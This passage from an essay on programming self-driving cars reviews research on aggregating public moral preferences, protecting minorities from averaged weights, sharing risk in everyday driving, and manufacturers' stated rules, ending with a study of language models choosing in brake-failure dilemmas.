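Ben and Carla would outvote Ann, but averaging everyone's weights produces Ann's choice because her weights are larger. The averaged weights give a result of 84% to 16% for killing the pedestrian. Calculating each voter's probable choice first and then counting gives about 56% to 44% for sparing the pedestrian. In this model, large weights mainly mean that a person's answers were predictable, so someone who always follows one crude rule can outweigh several people who hesitate. It might be fair for Ann to prevail if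 she cared far more than the others, but her larger weights don't establish that.

Noothigattu and colleagues tested how often the shortcut goes wrong by comparing it with a slower voting method. In the slower method, they drew voters at random, ranked the options using each voter's own weights, and combined the rankings with the Borda count. On 3,000 test dilemmas, the two methods chose the same outcome 98.2% of the time when there were two options and 95.1% when there were ten. Cases like Ann's therefore seem to be rare in the Moral Machine data.

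Those percentages measure how often the two methods agree, so they don't show whether the choices were right. If every respondent wanted cars to save executives first, both methods would do so and the accuracy would be 100%. The percentages also don't show that the slower vote represents the respondents, because both methods rely on the same fitted weights. Fourteen answers are too few to estimate 23 weights precisely. In the team's simulations with 20 features, 30 answers per voter identified the electorate's true winner only 74.6% of the time, and 100 answers raised this to 88.2%.

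The researchers acknowledge the shortage and expect much of the error to cancel out across so many voters. They also point to later work that improved predictions by assuming that all voters' weights come from a common distribution. This assumption is statistically sensible, but it fills the gaps in each person's answers with something close to the average person's, which makes unusual voters look more ordinary than they are. Some of the team had better data when they helped a Pittsburgh charity decide where to send donated food. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and staff, many of whom answered up to 100 questions. The models predicted their choices with roughly 90% accuracy.

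In *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems*, Fioravanti, Rahwan and Tohmé (2022) extend the theorem to other ways of defining the best option. They suggest that a designer could justify what a car did by citing the merits of the many respected voting rules that would pick the same outcome. I doubt an injured cyclist would be persuaded, because those merits belong to votes among simulated people who have the same values, and her complaint may be that hers are different.

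### A model tested on people's choices

In a more modest recent project, *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions*, Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025) did check their model against what people chose. They recruited 89 people at a Dutch university, most of them students, and kept the answers of 87. Each participant faced 24 choices between two actions by a car and could reject both. The actions differed in physical harm, psychological harm, how responsible the victim was for the danger, how much of a normal lifespan the victim had already lived, whether the car broke the law, and environmental damage.

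The resulting "Ethical Goal Function" works in two stages. If one action could cause serious injury or death and the other at most a minor injury, the car takes the less harmful action. If both are in the same category, it adds up weights for the six features and picks the action with the higher total, using one set of weights for serious cases and another for mild ones.

The model predicted 63.8% of participants' choices. That is much lower than 98.2%, but this test is harder because it compares the model with people instead of with another calculation. Participants seldom rejected both actions, so guessing would have been right nearly half the time.

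Disagreement may explain part of the shortfall. If 64% of people always choose one action and 36% always choose the other, a model that makes the same prediction for everybody can be right at most 64% of the time, whatever its weights. Gros and colleagues fitted one set of weights to everybody and note that a model allowing for individual differences would need more data. Until somebody fits such a model, we can't tell from the 63.8% how much of the error comes from careless answers and how much from people wanting different things.

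The pooled weights also have a consequence that the participants might not endorse. In serious cases, a death scores 1.15 points worse than a severe injury, while harming somebody who was not fully responsible for the danger scores between 1.40 and 1.90 points worse than harming somebody who was. Other things being equal, a car using these weights would therefore kill a person who was fully responsible for the danger to avoid severely injuring one who wasn't. The researchers want to keep updating the function as the public reacts to it, so the public would need a clear explanation of results like this.

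### What a minority gets from an average

*Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) shows that when two groups want different things, averaging weights gives the minority less influence than its share of the population. Influence in proportion to each group's size might seem fairer.

Each group's weights can be treated as an arrow. Two groups agree about everything if their arrows point the same way. They disagree in half of all cases if the arrows are 90 degrees apart, in five sixths of cases at 150 degrees, and in every case at 180 degrees, when the arrows point in opposite directions. To keep the mathematics simple, this model assumes that everyone in a group has the same weights, that all arrows are equally long, and that the differences between options are equally likely to point in any direction.

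Suppose 70% of people care only about how much harm the car does, and 30% care only about whether it obeys the law. These concerns are independent, so the arrows representing them are at 90 degrees. Averaging them gives harm a weight of 0.7 and legality a weight of 0.3. When the two concerns conflict, the minority's preferred option wins only if the options differ more than about 2.3 times as much in legality as in harm (0.7 ÷ 0.3), measured on comparable scales.

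To find out how often that happens, let α be the minority's share of the population and θ the angle between the two groups. The average arrow lies at an angle φ from the majority's, where

tan φ = α sin θ ÷ (1 − α + α cos θ)

and the minority wins φ/θ of the disputed cases. With α = 0.3 and θ = 90°, φ is 23.2°, so the minority wins 23.2 ÷ 90, or about 26%.

| Angle between the groups | Cases in which they disagree | Disputed cases that a 30% minority wins |
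|---|---|---|
| 30° | 17% | 29.6% |
| 90° | 50% | 25.8% |
| 120° | 67% | 21.1% |
| 150° | 83% | 12.5% |
| 180° | 100% | 0% |

A minority whose views are close to the majority's gets nearly its full share of influence, while one with very different views gets very little, even though it most needs protection from the majority's choices. When the two arrows are 150 degrees apart, most of the minority's arrow points against the majority's. That part shortens the average arrow but doesn't turn it, and only the direction affects what the car does.

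Averaging still serves minorities better than a majority vote on each case, in which the 30% would lose every dispute. Real groups are less uniform than these, but Feffer and colleagues argue that variety within groups would not eliminate the problem. The exact percentages depend on their assumptions.

### When people know that their answers count

The percentages in the table hold only if people answer honestly. If a government announced that it would average people's answers and program cars with the result, some people would have a reason to exaggerate.

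In the 90-degree case, the majority's honest weights are 1 on harm and 0 on the law. Suppose it instead reports 0.90 on harm and −0.43 on the law, as if it wanted cars to break the law. The minority's honest report contributes 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 to the average weight on the law, and the majority's report contributes 0.7 × −0.43 = −0.3. These cancel, so the car gives weight only to harm, as the majority wanted. The minority can't improve its position by changing its report, because its honest report already moves the average toward the law as far as a 30% share can.

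Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority can always do this, whatever the minority reports. An outcome is stable if neither group could do better by changing only its own report. Whenever a stable outcome exists, the majority wins every disputed case. For a 30% minority, one exists as long as the angle is below about 155 degrees, so the minority's 26% and 12.5% both fall to zero. Above that angle, there is no stable outcome.

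Respondents to a binding survey would have a motive to exaggerate their preferences, which visitors to the Moral Machine did not. Feffer and colleagues argue that respondents could do this without conspiring if they knew roughly how big the groups were and which way the average was heading. In practice, a motoring club could tell its members to drag every slider to the end.

### Medians, lotteries and discussion

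A median is much harder to manipulate than an average. Suppose five people want cars to leave cyclists 1.0, 1.2, 1.5, 1.5 and 2.0 metres of space. The average is 1.44 metres and the median is 1.5. If the person who wants 1.0 metres says 0 instead, the average drops to 1.24 but the median stays at 1.5. For a single number like this, the median seems clearly better.

When each person has a list of weights, a program can take the median of each weight separately. This would stop Ann from outvoting Ben and Carla. But if 70% of people have identical weights, every median matches the majority's weight, so the minority loses every dispute even if everybody is honest. Groups can also sometimes gain by lying together, although a person can't gain by lying alone.

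Another method is to pick one voter at random and follow her preference. A 30% minority then wins 30% of disputes on average, and nobody gains by lying, because any voter's answer might decide the outcome.

| Method | Disputed cases won by a 30% minority at 90°, if all are honest | Can one person gain by lying? |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote on each case | 0% | No, with two options |
| Average of the weights | 25.8% | Yes |
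| Median of each weight | 0% | No |
| Randomly drawn voter | 30% on average | No |

Feffer and colleagues report that economists have long found the random voter unattractive because it leaves too much to chance and ignores everyone who isn't drawn. With cars, the timing of the draw also matters. If a ministry drew one voter for the whole country, that person's opinions would govern every car for years. If each car drew a new voter in each crash, the minority would reliably get its 30%, but people with the most disturbing views would decide what happened in a few crashes. A lottery among rules that a legislature had already found acceptable would be much easier to defend.

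Unlike these methods, discussion can change people's preferences before anyone counts them. Feffer and colleagues cite research suggesting that voting leads to better results when people also deliberate. Under their formula, if a citizens' panel brought the two groups from 150 degrees apart to 90, they would disagree in half of all cases instead of five sixths, and the minority would win 26% of the remaining disputes instead of 12.5%. Discussion might also drive the groups further apart, and some disagreement would remain however long they talked, so a panel still needs a way to vote at the end.

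### Taking turns

Minorities can also get a proportional say over a series of decisions. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (Chandak, Goel and Peters, 2023) studies rules under which a group of 30% of voters who always agree gets its way in at least about 30% of decisions.

One of these rules, Sequential Phragmén, in effect gives points to voters who get their way. Each decision adds 1 point, split equally among the winning option's supporters, and the rule picks the option whose supporters would have the fewest points each afterwards. Suppose seven voters always want one thing and three always want another. The first decision would give each majority voter 1/7 of a point or each minority voter 1/3, so the majority wins. The majority also wins the second, because its voters would then have 2/7 each, still less than 1/3. A third win would bring them to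 3/7, which is more than 1/3, so the minority wins the third decision. After ten decisions, the majority has won seven and the minority three.

Chandak and colleagues tried such rules on the Moral Machine data, treating a fitted model for each of 197 countries as one voter. They picked outcomes on which the countries disagreed, because random outcomes usually produced very similar preferences. For comparison, they trained a single model on 100 answers from each country. This combined model made the same choice as a simple vote for the most popular option in 84% of rounds, so equal samples did not give every country equal influence. The proportional rules spread satisfaction much more evenly among countries.

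Taking turns suits a university department that hires one person a year, which is one of the paper's examples, but it doesn't suit crashes. The rule would be fair to the voters but not to the pedestrians. Two pedestrians could step into the road in identical circumstances, and one would die because it was the minority's turn to decide.

Taking turns makes more sense for the rules themselves. Chandak and colleagues suggest using their methods to write a coalition government's programme, in which each party wins on some issues. A legislature could use them to set passing distances, speeds near schools, and how long a car waits behind a cyclist. A minority would get its way on some of these questions, and every car would then follow the same settings every day.

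### Letting minorities rule options out

The newest method identifies the rules society can accept, rather than the one it likes best. Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, give three reasons for rejecting an option: too few people approve of it, it places a disproportionate burden on some minority, or a clearly better option exists. Any number of options may remain, and somebody else, such as a parliament, chooses among them.

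The basic version gives a group veto power in proportion to its size, and the majority can't override the veto. A group can block an option if none of its members approves of it and they all prefer a large enough share of the other options to it. For a group with 30% of the voters, that share must be above 70%. With 100 possible rules for cars, the group can therefore block any that all its members rank among their worst 29.

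Proportional vetoes alone let through options that hardly anyone likes, so Dong and colleagues also propose a version in which a group's power depends on how many people approve of the option. If everyone outside the group approves, a group of s people out of n can block a share of the options equal to

s ÷ (n − s)

This gives 11% for a tenth of the voters, 43% for three tenths and 100% for half. Small minorities keep a veto roughly proportional to their size, while half the voters can block anything they disapprove of.

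The researchers ran 60 simulated elections on the Moral Machine data, each with 137 countries voting on 100 randomly generated policies. In every election, the basic version accepted at least one policy that fewer than half the countries approved of, while the revised version never did. Every election also had at least one policy that all 137 countries approved of. Accepting every policy that half the countries approved of never meant accepting one that a minority could have blocked under the basic version. It did in 37 of 60 elections about who should receive donated kidneys.

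So countries may disagree mildly enough about crash dilemmas for a plain majority threshold to protect minorities. The evidence is indirect, because the researchers had to infer which policies each country would approve of. In half the elections, they assumed that a country approves of its favourite 20%, 30% or 40% of policies. Using one set of weights per country also hides every minority within it, whom a veto is supposed to protect.

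A veto over a share of the options also gives power to whoever draws up the list. With ten serious proposals, a 30% minority can block its worst two. If a ministry adds ten absurd proposals that everyone ranks last, the minority's veto covers only absurd ones, so it can no longer block any serious proposal. As with the extra barrier paths, the result changes even though nobody's opinion has changed. An independent body would have to keep the list short and serious.

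### Counting people or counting countries

Noothigattu and colleagues gave each person one vote, while Dong and colleagues gave one to each country. The choice can reverse the result. In the Moral Machine's country comparison, the smallest sample had 101 respondents and the largest had 448,125, about a fifth of all participants. If every respondent counts equally, the country with the largest sample has 4,437 times as much influence as the one with the smallest. Giving countries equal weight instead makes each respondent in the smallest sample count 4,437 times as much as one in the largest.

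Suppose 45% of respondents in the largest country want cars to put pedestrians first, compared with 80% in each of two countries with 101 respondents. These percentages are invented.

| What counts equally | Support for putting pedestrians first | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Each respondent | 45.0% | Rejected |
| Each country | 68.3% | Adopted |

Small samples are a less serious objection to counting countries equally than they seem. A sample of 101 people is imprecise, but averaging 130 countries cancels out most of the random error. It doesn't remove any bias that the samples share, such as a surplus of young graduates.

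If researchers count every respondent equally, a country's influence depends on how many of its residents visited the survey website, which no theory of democracy recommends. To count people equally, they would have to weight each country's answers by its population, which would give India several thousand times as much influence as Iceland.

Whether to count countries or people depends on what the rule is for. If governments are negotiating a minimum standard that each must agree to adopt, it makes sense to count countries and use a method based on vetoes, since any government could refuse to sign. If one authority made rules for the whole world, counting countries equally would be hard to justify, because it would give some people thousands of times as much say as others. A rule for Reykjavik's streets doesn't require combining preferences across countries, because the people who cross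 those streets can vote on it themselves.

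## Sharing risk in ordinary driving

Most of the preferences that researchers have tried to combine are about crash dilemmas, but some people who build self-driving cars think such dilemmas hardly matter. David Twohig, who has worked for Waymo, calls them a myth. The reasoning, according to Caradisiac's *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir* (August 2026), is that a self-driving car should, in theory, never get into a position where it can't prevent the crash.

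Critics cited in *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet* (2023) argue that crash dilemmas are unlikely on real roads, that a car would struggle to recognise one, and that it couldn't control its movements reliably enough to carry out the chosen response.

### Whether crash dilemmas are too rare to matter

Twohig's claim is too strong. Goodall (2014), in *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles*, points out that a car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour needs about three seconds to stop, and software cannot predict with certainty what everyone nearby will do in that time. Some drivers approach a queue at speed and move into an empty turning lane at the last moment. Until they move, this looks exactly like the start of a rear-end crash, so a car programmed to avoid all risk would constantly have to dodge such drivers. Even if every vehicle drove itself perfectly, deer could still run into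 the road, and the United States had 256,000 crashes with wildlife in 2000.

Dilemmas may well be rare, but many could still occur each year across all the world's driving. Freewheeling's *Why Doesn’t the AV Industry Care About the “Trolley Problem”?* cites an estimate that people drive 12 trillion miles a year worldwide. Nobody knows how often dilemmas occur, but if one came up every 12 billion miles, for example, there would be about 1,000 a year. At that rate, there would be only about a 2% chance that Waymo's 271 million driverless miles included even one, so a company could operate for years without finding out how its cars behave in a dilemma. This supports Bonnefon and colleagues' 2015 reply that the software needs a rule for such cases even if they almost never happen.

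The whole design doesn't have to be based on the rule for a rare case, though. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (Goodall, 2016) uses dilemmas mainly to test rules that engineers have reached in other ways. Suppose a car must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom is wearing a helmet. A car that minimises injuries would hit the rider with the helmet, because he is more likely to survive. That would put him at a disadvantage for protecting himself. An engineer who notices this might decide that the car should ignore helmets.

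Too much attention to dilemmas may also do harm. The World Economic Forum's *Why we have the ethics of self-driving cars all wrong* (2018) warns that people overestimate vivid dangers, and that confusing thought experiments with reality could delay the introduction of cars that are safer than human drivers.

Critics also object that dilemmas are artificial because they offer two options with certain results. In Millar's tunnel problem, the car must hit either the child or the wall. Goodall suggests that a real car could swerve as far as possible without touching the wall, giving the child a chance to move just enough to survive. A real car also has to estimate what is around it. It might estimate a 90% chance that there is a pedestrian on the pavement ahead, a 70% chance that she will run into the road if she is there, and a 2% chance that another vehicle is in the next lane. The chance that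 somebody runs out is then 63%. Whether the car should change lanes also depends on how likely each event is to cause a collision, how bad the collision would be, and for whom. Including uncertainty makes the choice more realistic, but the choice still puts one person's safety ahead of another's.

### Risk without a crash in sight

Himmelreich calls extreme situations a distraction and thinks the hard questions come up in mundane ones, such as approaching a pedestrian crossing. Roff (2018) similarly argues that many design choices in the mathematics behind self-driving cars matter far more morally than the trolley problem.

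Goodall's examples of ordinary driving decisions include where the car sits in its lane, how much room it leaves a pedestrian and how closely it follows the vehicle in front. Drivers rarely think of these as moral decisions, but as with left turns, small risks add up to injuries across a whole fleet. Goodall describes a patent for a car that, when driving between a large truck and a small car, moves away from the truck and towards the small car, because hitting the small car would probably do less damage. Over millions of miles, without either group being asked, people in small cars would have slightly more crashes and truck drivers slightly fewer.

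Following distance can have a similar effect. Heavy vehicles do more damage in a collision, so a self-driving car might stay further back from them than from small ones. It would then run into small cars more often. If people on low incomes own most of the small cars, a setting that engineers chose purely for safety would put more of the danger on them.

### Three places to pass a cyclist

In risk analysis, "risk" means the probability of harm multiplied by its severity. Leaving aside delay and discomfort, the penalty for a path is the sum of everyone's risks, each multiplied by the weight given to that person's safety.

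Suppose a self-driving car has to pass between a cyclist on one side and a truck on the other. The table gives hypothetical chances of serious injury per million passes. All injuries are equally severe, and the truck driver is safe in his cab.

| Car's position | Risk to occupant | Risk to cyclist | Total | Highest individual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the cyclist | 1 | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| In the middle | 2 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
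| Close to the truck | 6 | 1 | 7 | 6 |

A car that puts its occupant first passes close to the cyclist. A car that minimises either total risk or the highest risk to any individual stays in the middle. A car that counts only other people's safety moves towards the truck. A fleet making a million such passes a day would seriously injure about nine people a day if its cars passed close to cyclists, five if they stayed in the middle and seven if they passed close to trucks.

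Minimising total risk and protecting the worst-off person can lead to different choices. If passing close to the truck carried a risk of 4 for the occupant and 0.5 for the other person, the total would be 4.5, slightly lower than the middle position's 5. But the occupant's risk would be higher than anyone's in the middle position, so a car that protected the worst-off person would stay in the middle.

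Deciding whose preferences should govern the car now means deciding who sets the weights. If the cyclist's safety has a weight of 1 and the occupant's a weight of w, the three positions in the table have weighted risks of w + 8, 2w + 3 and 6w + 1. The middle position has the lowest weighted risk whenever w is between 0.5 and 5. Someone who thinks the occupant should count double can therefore agree on where the car should drive with someone who thinks the cyclist should count one and a half times as much. In other cases, such as the cyclist on the two-lane road, a smaller change in the weights can alter what the car does.

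Self-driving cars also need to weigh convenience against risk. Goodall cites figures from 2015 in which the US Department of Transportation valued preventing a death at $9.4 million and an hour of one person's travel time at $13.30. At those values, saving a minute spent behind a cyclist is worth as much as avoiding about a 1-in-42-million chance of a death. A car with one occupant that used these values would overtake to save the minute only if doing so added less than that to the risk. If ten other people were stuck behind it, their time would count as well, and the limit would rise to about 1 in 4 million.

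Another patent, Google's, shows how an ordinary-looking setting can contain a moral choice. In its example, a self-driving car has stopped behind a truck that hides the traffic light and must decide whether to change lanes for a better view. The patent assigns 100,000 points to hitting a pedestrian and 50 to interfering with a planned right turn. A car that used those numbers everywhere would treat interfering with its turn as equal to a 1-in-2,000 chance of hitting a pedestrian. By the department's figures, that chance of a fatal collision is equivalent to losing about 350 hours of one person's time. Goodall stresses that the patent's numbers are only examples, but a real car would need numbers of the same kind.

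A car that weighs risks can avoid some bad choices that a strict order of priorities would produce. Goodall considers a car that must avoid pedestrians and cyclists first, other vehicles second and objects third. Such a car might speed up for a 1% chance of avoiding another vehicle, when it could have braked and had only a minor collision. He also warns against using the value of a statistical life when someone is almost certain to die. That value, $9.4 million, helps a government choose between safety improvements, but it doesn't entitle anyone who pays that sum to kill a person. Goodall therefore suggests that the weight given to a life should rise steeply as death becomes more likely.

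### A planner with five principles

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) turned these ideas into working, publicly available software. The program picks the path with the lowest penalty score, then repeats the process a moment later.

A neural network predicts where other people will go, which gives the chance of a collision. The program rates the harm on a scale from 0 to 1, mainly by how abruptly the collision would change a person's speed:

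change in A's speed = speed at which A and B meet × B's mass ÷ (A's mass + B's mass)

If a 1,500-kilogram car hits a cyclist who weighs 100 kilograms with her bicycle, her speed changes 15 times as much as the car's. The researchers used American crash records to estimate how injury relates to speed, separately for people with and without a protective shell. They deliberately left out age and sex.

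The program combines five principles. One sets a maximum acceptable risk and works as a filter. The car may not exceed the limit if it has an acceptable alternative, so it can't make a dangerous pass when it could stay behind the cyclist. The other four determine the cost of each path:

- Minimising overall risk adds the average risk to everyone the car has detected.
- Equal treatment adds the average difference in risk between pairs of people.
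- Priority for the worst-off adds the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely it is.
- Responsibility subtracts part of the risk to people who helped to create the danger.

People can be responsible because they broke a traffic rule, because they had room to avoid the collision, or because they are in something heavy and fast. The last reason resembles Kauppinen's argument that occupants create the danger. The car gives less weight to the safety of people who are responsible, but it always gives some weight, even to a jaywalker's safety. Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge that software can't be expected to distinguish a careless pedestrian from one who is running for his life.

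Equal treatment can lead to a bad choice if it has too much weight. Suppose the car between the cyclist and the truck had a fourth option that gave both people a risk of 3 in a million. This would endanger the occupant more than the middle position does and wouldn't help the cyclist. But if average risk and equality have equal weights, the fourth option scores 3 + 0 = 3 and the middle scores 2.5 + 1 = 3.5, so the car, which picks the lowest score, would choose the fourth. Philosophers call this "levelling down". With two people, engineers can prevent it by giving equality less than half the weight of average risk.

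Geisslinger and colleagues compared their ethical planner with a selfish one, which considered only the risk to its own car, and a standard one, which ignored risk. They ran all three in 2,000 simulated traffic scenes from the United States, Europe and China, some recorded from real traffic and others designed to be dangerous. Because most risks were close to zero, the researchers looked at the 100 highest for each group of road users. The ethical planner exposed its own car to about the same risk as the selfish one did, but exposed other people, especially pedestrians and cyclists, to clearly less. Pedestrians and cyclists still faced more risk than car occupants because collisions hurt them more.

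These results are encouraging but limited. The planner was designed to reduce its own estimates of risk, so a drop in those estimates is unsurprising. In the simulated crashes, total harm to people outside the car was similar under the ethical and selfish planners, although there were few crashes to compare. The simulated road users also didn't react to the car, so the researchers left responsibility out of the test.

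Geisslinger and colleagues gave the principles equal weights as an example and didn't recommend any particular values. Society has to decide how to share risk, and their software can then apply that decision. The researchers want all road users to agree on the weights, and suggest that countries, cultures or even individuals might choose different ones.

### What considering others costs the occupant

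In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) measured more directly the trade-off between a car's own risk and everyone else's. They argue that two people in the same encounter can face different risks, partly because one may be worse at predicting what the other will do. A self-driving car that overtakes through a driver's blind spot and cuts in may have calculated that it has enough room, but the driver doesn't know that.

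They criticise Geisslinger and colleagues for missing such differences. This seems only partly fair, because the earlier planner already accounts for the greater harm a collision does to a cyclist than to a driver. But it estimates the chance of a collision only from the information available to the self-driving car.

Tolksdorf and colleagues simulated 683 scenes at a T-junction, at a merge and on a motorway. An egoistic car minimised only its own risk, an altruistic car minimised only other road users' risk, and a collective car minimised the average of the two. All three also tried to make progress towards their destination.

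Compared with the egoistic car, the collective car reduced the risk cost for each other road user by 8.4% to 22.3%, while its own risk cost rose by 7.5% to 8.7%. If an occupant had a one-in-a-million chance of injury on a trip, an increase of that size would raise it to about 1.08 in a million. The collective car also lost very little time, travelling only about 1% less far than the egoistic car in the T-junction scenes, which made up 547 of the 683. In one of these scenes, the egoistic car turned left before the other traffic arrived, while the collective car let a vehicle pass first.

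The altruistic car did worst overall. Compared with the collective car, it took on much more risk without consistently making other people much safer. Similarly, in the example with the cyclist and the truck, a car that counts only the cyclist's safety adds 4 to the occupant's risk to reduce the cyclist's by 2.

"Risk cost" includes the researchers' assumptions about how well other people can predict the car, so it isn't a count of injuries and may rise when a manoeuvre would surprise a driver who is in no real danger. The scenes also mainly involved other vehicles, so they are weaker evidence about pedestrians. Still, both planning studies suggest that in ordinary traffic, occupants can make other people considerably safer while giving up little themselves. The case for putting the occupant first is much weaker here than in a crash dilemma, where protecting others could kill her. People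 may also agree more easily, as Krügel and Uhl's eight-country study of risk suggests.

### How people judge everyday driving

Setting the weights from public opinion requires knowing how people judge ordinary driving, which researchers have only recently begun to study. *Morality on the road* (Pflanzer, Cecchini and colleagues, 2025) tested a theory that people judge a situation by the agent (the driver's character and intentions), the deed (whether the driver follows the rules) and the consequence.

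The 274 participants, who all had at least a master's degree in philosophy, each read two short stories. In one, a caring or abusive parent is late taking a child to school and comes to a yellow light. The parent either stops or speeds up, and the child either gets to school on time or misses school because of a minor crash. Participants rated from 1 to 10 how acceptable the parent's behaviour was.

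All three factors affected the ratings, and the deed had the largest effect. Following the rules raised the average rating by 2.7 points, compared with 1.1 for a good outcome. A good driver who broke the rules scored 4.6, about the same as a bad driver who followed them (4.7). The other story, about taking a cat to the vet, produced no clear pattern.

Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026), in *Goodness behind a wheel*, gave slightly adapted versions of the two stories to 457 professional ethicists. About half read the stories, and the rest watched them as animated videos. The driver's character had the largest effect overall, but the effects of rules and outcomes depended on the format.

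| Difference in average rating | Ethicists who read the stories | Ethicists who watched videos |
|---|---|---|
| Good driver over bad driver | +1.1 | +3.7 |
| Following the rules over breaking them | −1.4 | +1.7 |
| Good outcome over bad outcome | +2.0 | +0.1 |

The ethicists who read the stories rated rule-breakers higher than rule-followers. This was the opposite of the 2025 result, although the text was nearly the same, and the researchers have no compelling explanation for the reversal. In a second experiment, 146 students watched scenes on a 360-degree screen. Character again made the largest difference, about three points, while rules and outcomes each made a difference of less than one point.

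These numbers would be a poor basis for a car's weights. The importance of obeying traffic law shouldn't depend on whether someone reads about a yellow light or watches it change. The drivers were also human, and a self-driving car can't show bad character by, for example, being a cruel parent. Cecchini and colleagues suggest that gentle braking or courtesy at junctions could take the place of good character, but they didn't test this.

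Judging a manoeuvre by its outcome is also misleading, as Pflanzer and colleagues acknowledge, because the software has to choose before anyone knows the outcome. In the truck example, if the car passed a million cyclists at close range, it would hurt about eight of them. Almost every pass would look acceptable afterwards, even though the middle position would have been safer for the cyclist every time.

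In both studies of experts, participants' favoured moral theory made no clear difference to how they weighed the three factors. The researchers see this as a hopeful sign that people could agree on rules for cars. But people who favour the same theory can disagree, and in the 2025 study answers varied more within these groups than between them.

### Crossing the double yellow line

In *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025), Suryana, Calvert and colleagues asked 18 specialists about a self-driving car taking a passenger to an important meeting. The car catches up with a cyclist travelling at half its speed. A double yellow line forbids overtaking, but the opposite lane is empty.

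Only one specialist, a legal expert, explicitly said the car should stay behind the cyclist. Several others thought it should cross the line. They argued that a slow car would hold up traffic, that cyclists dislike having a car close behind them, and that an impatient passenger might take over the controls. Specialists on both sides appealed to safety, some because they thought overtaking was dangerous and others because they worried about the frustration and disruption waiting would cause.

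The researchers sorted the specialists' reasons into 13 categories, including safety, fairness, comfort, efficiency and obedience to the law. Safety generally came first, though one specialist pointed out that a car that accepted no risk would never move. Most of those who discussed the law thought the car could break a traffic rule if following it would defeat its purpose or cause other problems.

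The study interviewed few specialists, most of them from the Netherlands, the United States and Britain, so it is better evidence of the range of reasons than of how common each one is. The interviewers mainly asked what the car would do, so many specialists never said what it should do.

In the cost formula, these specialists give crossing the yellow line a penalty that good enough reasons can outweigh, while the law bans it. Some flexibility seems necessary, because if a branch blocks the lane, a car that never crosses the line has to wait until somebody clears it, an example Goodall repeats from Lin. But the passenger's meeting is a much weaker reason to cross than a blocked road. If her time is valued at $13.30 an hour, even ten minutes of it would justify only about a 1-in-4-million chance of a death.

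A legislature can also write the exception into the law, so that manufacturers don't have to program their cars to drive illegally. One of the specialists noted that British law lets drivers overtake a cyclist travelling below 10 miles an hour.

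## Who decides now: manufacturers, commissions and legislators

Most official rules for self-driving cars are much vaguer than Britain's rule about slow cyclists, so manufacturers decide how their cars divide most of the risk on the road.

### The answer Mercedes-Benz took back

In October 2016, Car and Driver published an interview with Christoph von Hugo, who managed driver assistance and active safety at Mercedes-Benz. As Morris (2016) reported in Fortune, von Hugo said the company's future self-driving cars would save the people inside, even if pedestrians died as a result. He reasoned that when a car can certainly save one life, it should save that one.

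This differs from the usual defences of occupant priority because it depends on how well the car can predict outcomes. A car can predict how its own airbags and crumple zones will behave more reliably than which way a pedestrian will jump. Suppose it can either save its occupant for certain or sacrifice her and give each of two pedestrians a 70% chance of living. Von Hugo's rule would have it save the occupant, although the other choice would save 1.4 people on average. Since a car can usually best predict what will happen to the people it carries, a rule that prioritises certainty will usually favour them, even if nobody thinks their lives are worth more.

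Daimler, which then owned Mercedes-Benz, disowned von Hugo's answer within days. In a statement printed in Jalopnik's *Now Mercedes Says Its Driverless Cars Won't Run Over Pedestrians*, the company said that neither programmers nor automated systems may weigh the value of human lives. It said that it had never decided in favour of occupants and that German law forbids choosing one person over another. It also said that von Hugo had been misquoted, but Car and Driver told Jalopnik it had heard of no error.

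In its correction, Daimler withdrew its earlier answer without replacing it. The company promised "the highest possible level of safety for all road users", which doesn't settle what a car should do when protecting one person endangers another. It also promised to follow the law and whatever society found acceptable. Jalopnik thought no carmaker had a good answer available, since a luxury brand would sound monstrous if it put its occupants first and would lose customers if it put pedestrians first.

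Companies that operate self-driving cars now tell the public more about their safety results than about the rules their cars follow. Waymo publishes crash counts, and a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles driven by its cars found 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers. Neither measure shows how the software weighs one person's safety against another's, because a car with excellent sensors would seldom get close enough to anyone for that weighing to matter.

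### Values nobody wrote down

Von Hugo at least stated a rule. More often, values enter a car through decisions that look purely technical, such as how sure the software must be before it brakes. Suppose it estimates a chance p that somebody is about to step into the road. An emergency stop would save her, but if nobody is there it could hurt a passenger. If H is the harm of hitting her and B the harm of a needless stop, the car should brake whenever p is above

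B ÷ (B + H)

An engineer who sets this threshold at 1% treats a collision with a pedestrian as 99 times as bad as a needless stop, while a threshold of 2% makes it 49 times as bad. If the company raises the threshold from 1% to 2% because passengers complain about jerky rides, it cuts the weight given to avoiding a collision, relative to avoiding a needless stop, by about half, perhaps without anyone discussing the ethics of the change.

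A company also makes a value judgment when it chooses which human drivers its software will copy. Suppose it has 1,000 recordings of drivers overtaking cyclists. In 600 of them the driver leaves one metre, and in the other 400 the driver leaves 1.5 metres. Software that copies the average will leave 1.2 metres. If the company first discards the closer passes, the software will leave 1.5 metres, which is safer for the cyclist.

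Researchers have also tested large language models, the technology behind chatbots, as drivers. In *Where is morality on wheels?*, Xu, Sengar and colleagues (2025) gave five of these models 13,122 scenarios in which the brakes failed and the car had to hit either a barrier or a group of two, four or six pedestrians. The passengers' chance of dying ranged from 20% to 60%, and the pedestrians' from 40% to 80%.

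Two of the models, Mistral-Large and GPT-4o Mini, saved the pedestrians every time, and GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo nearly always did. Moral Machine respondents did so in only 55% of comparable decisions. Always saving the pedestrians doesn't minimise overall harm, although Xu and colleagues see a tendency to minimise it in the models' choices. If six passengers each face a 60% risk of death and two pedestrians each face a 40% risk, hitting the barrier causes 3.6 deaths on average and hitting the pedestrians causes 0.8. Hitting the barrier causes more deaths on average in 19 of the 81 combinations of group size and risk.

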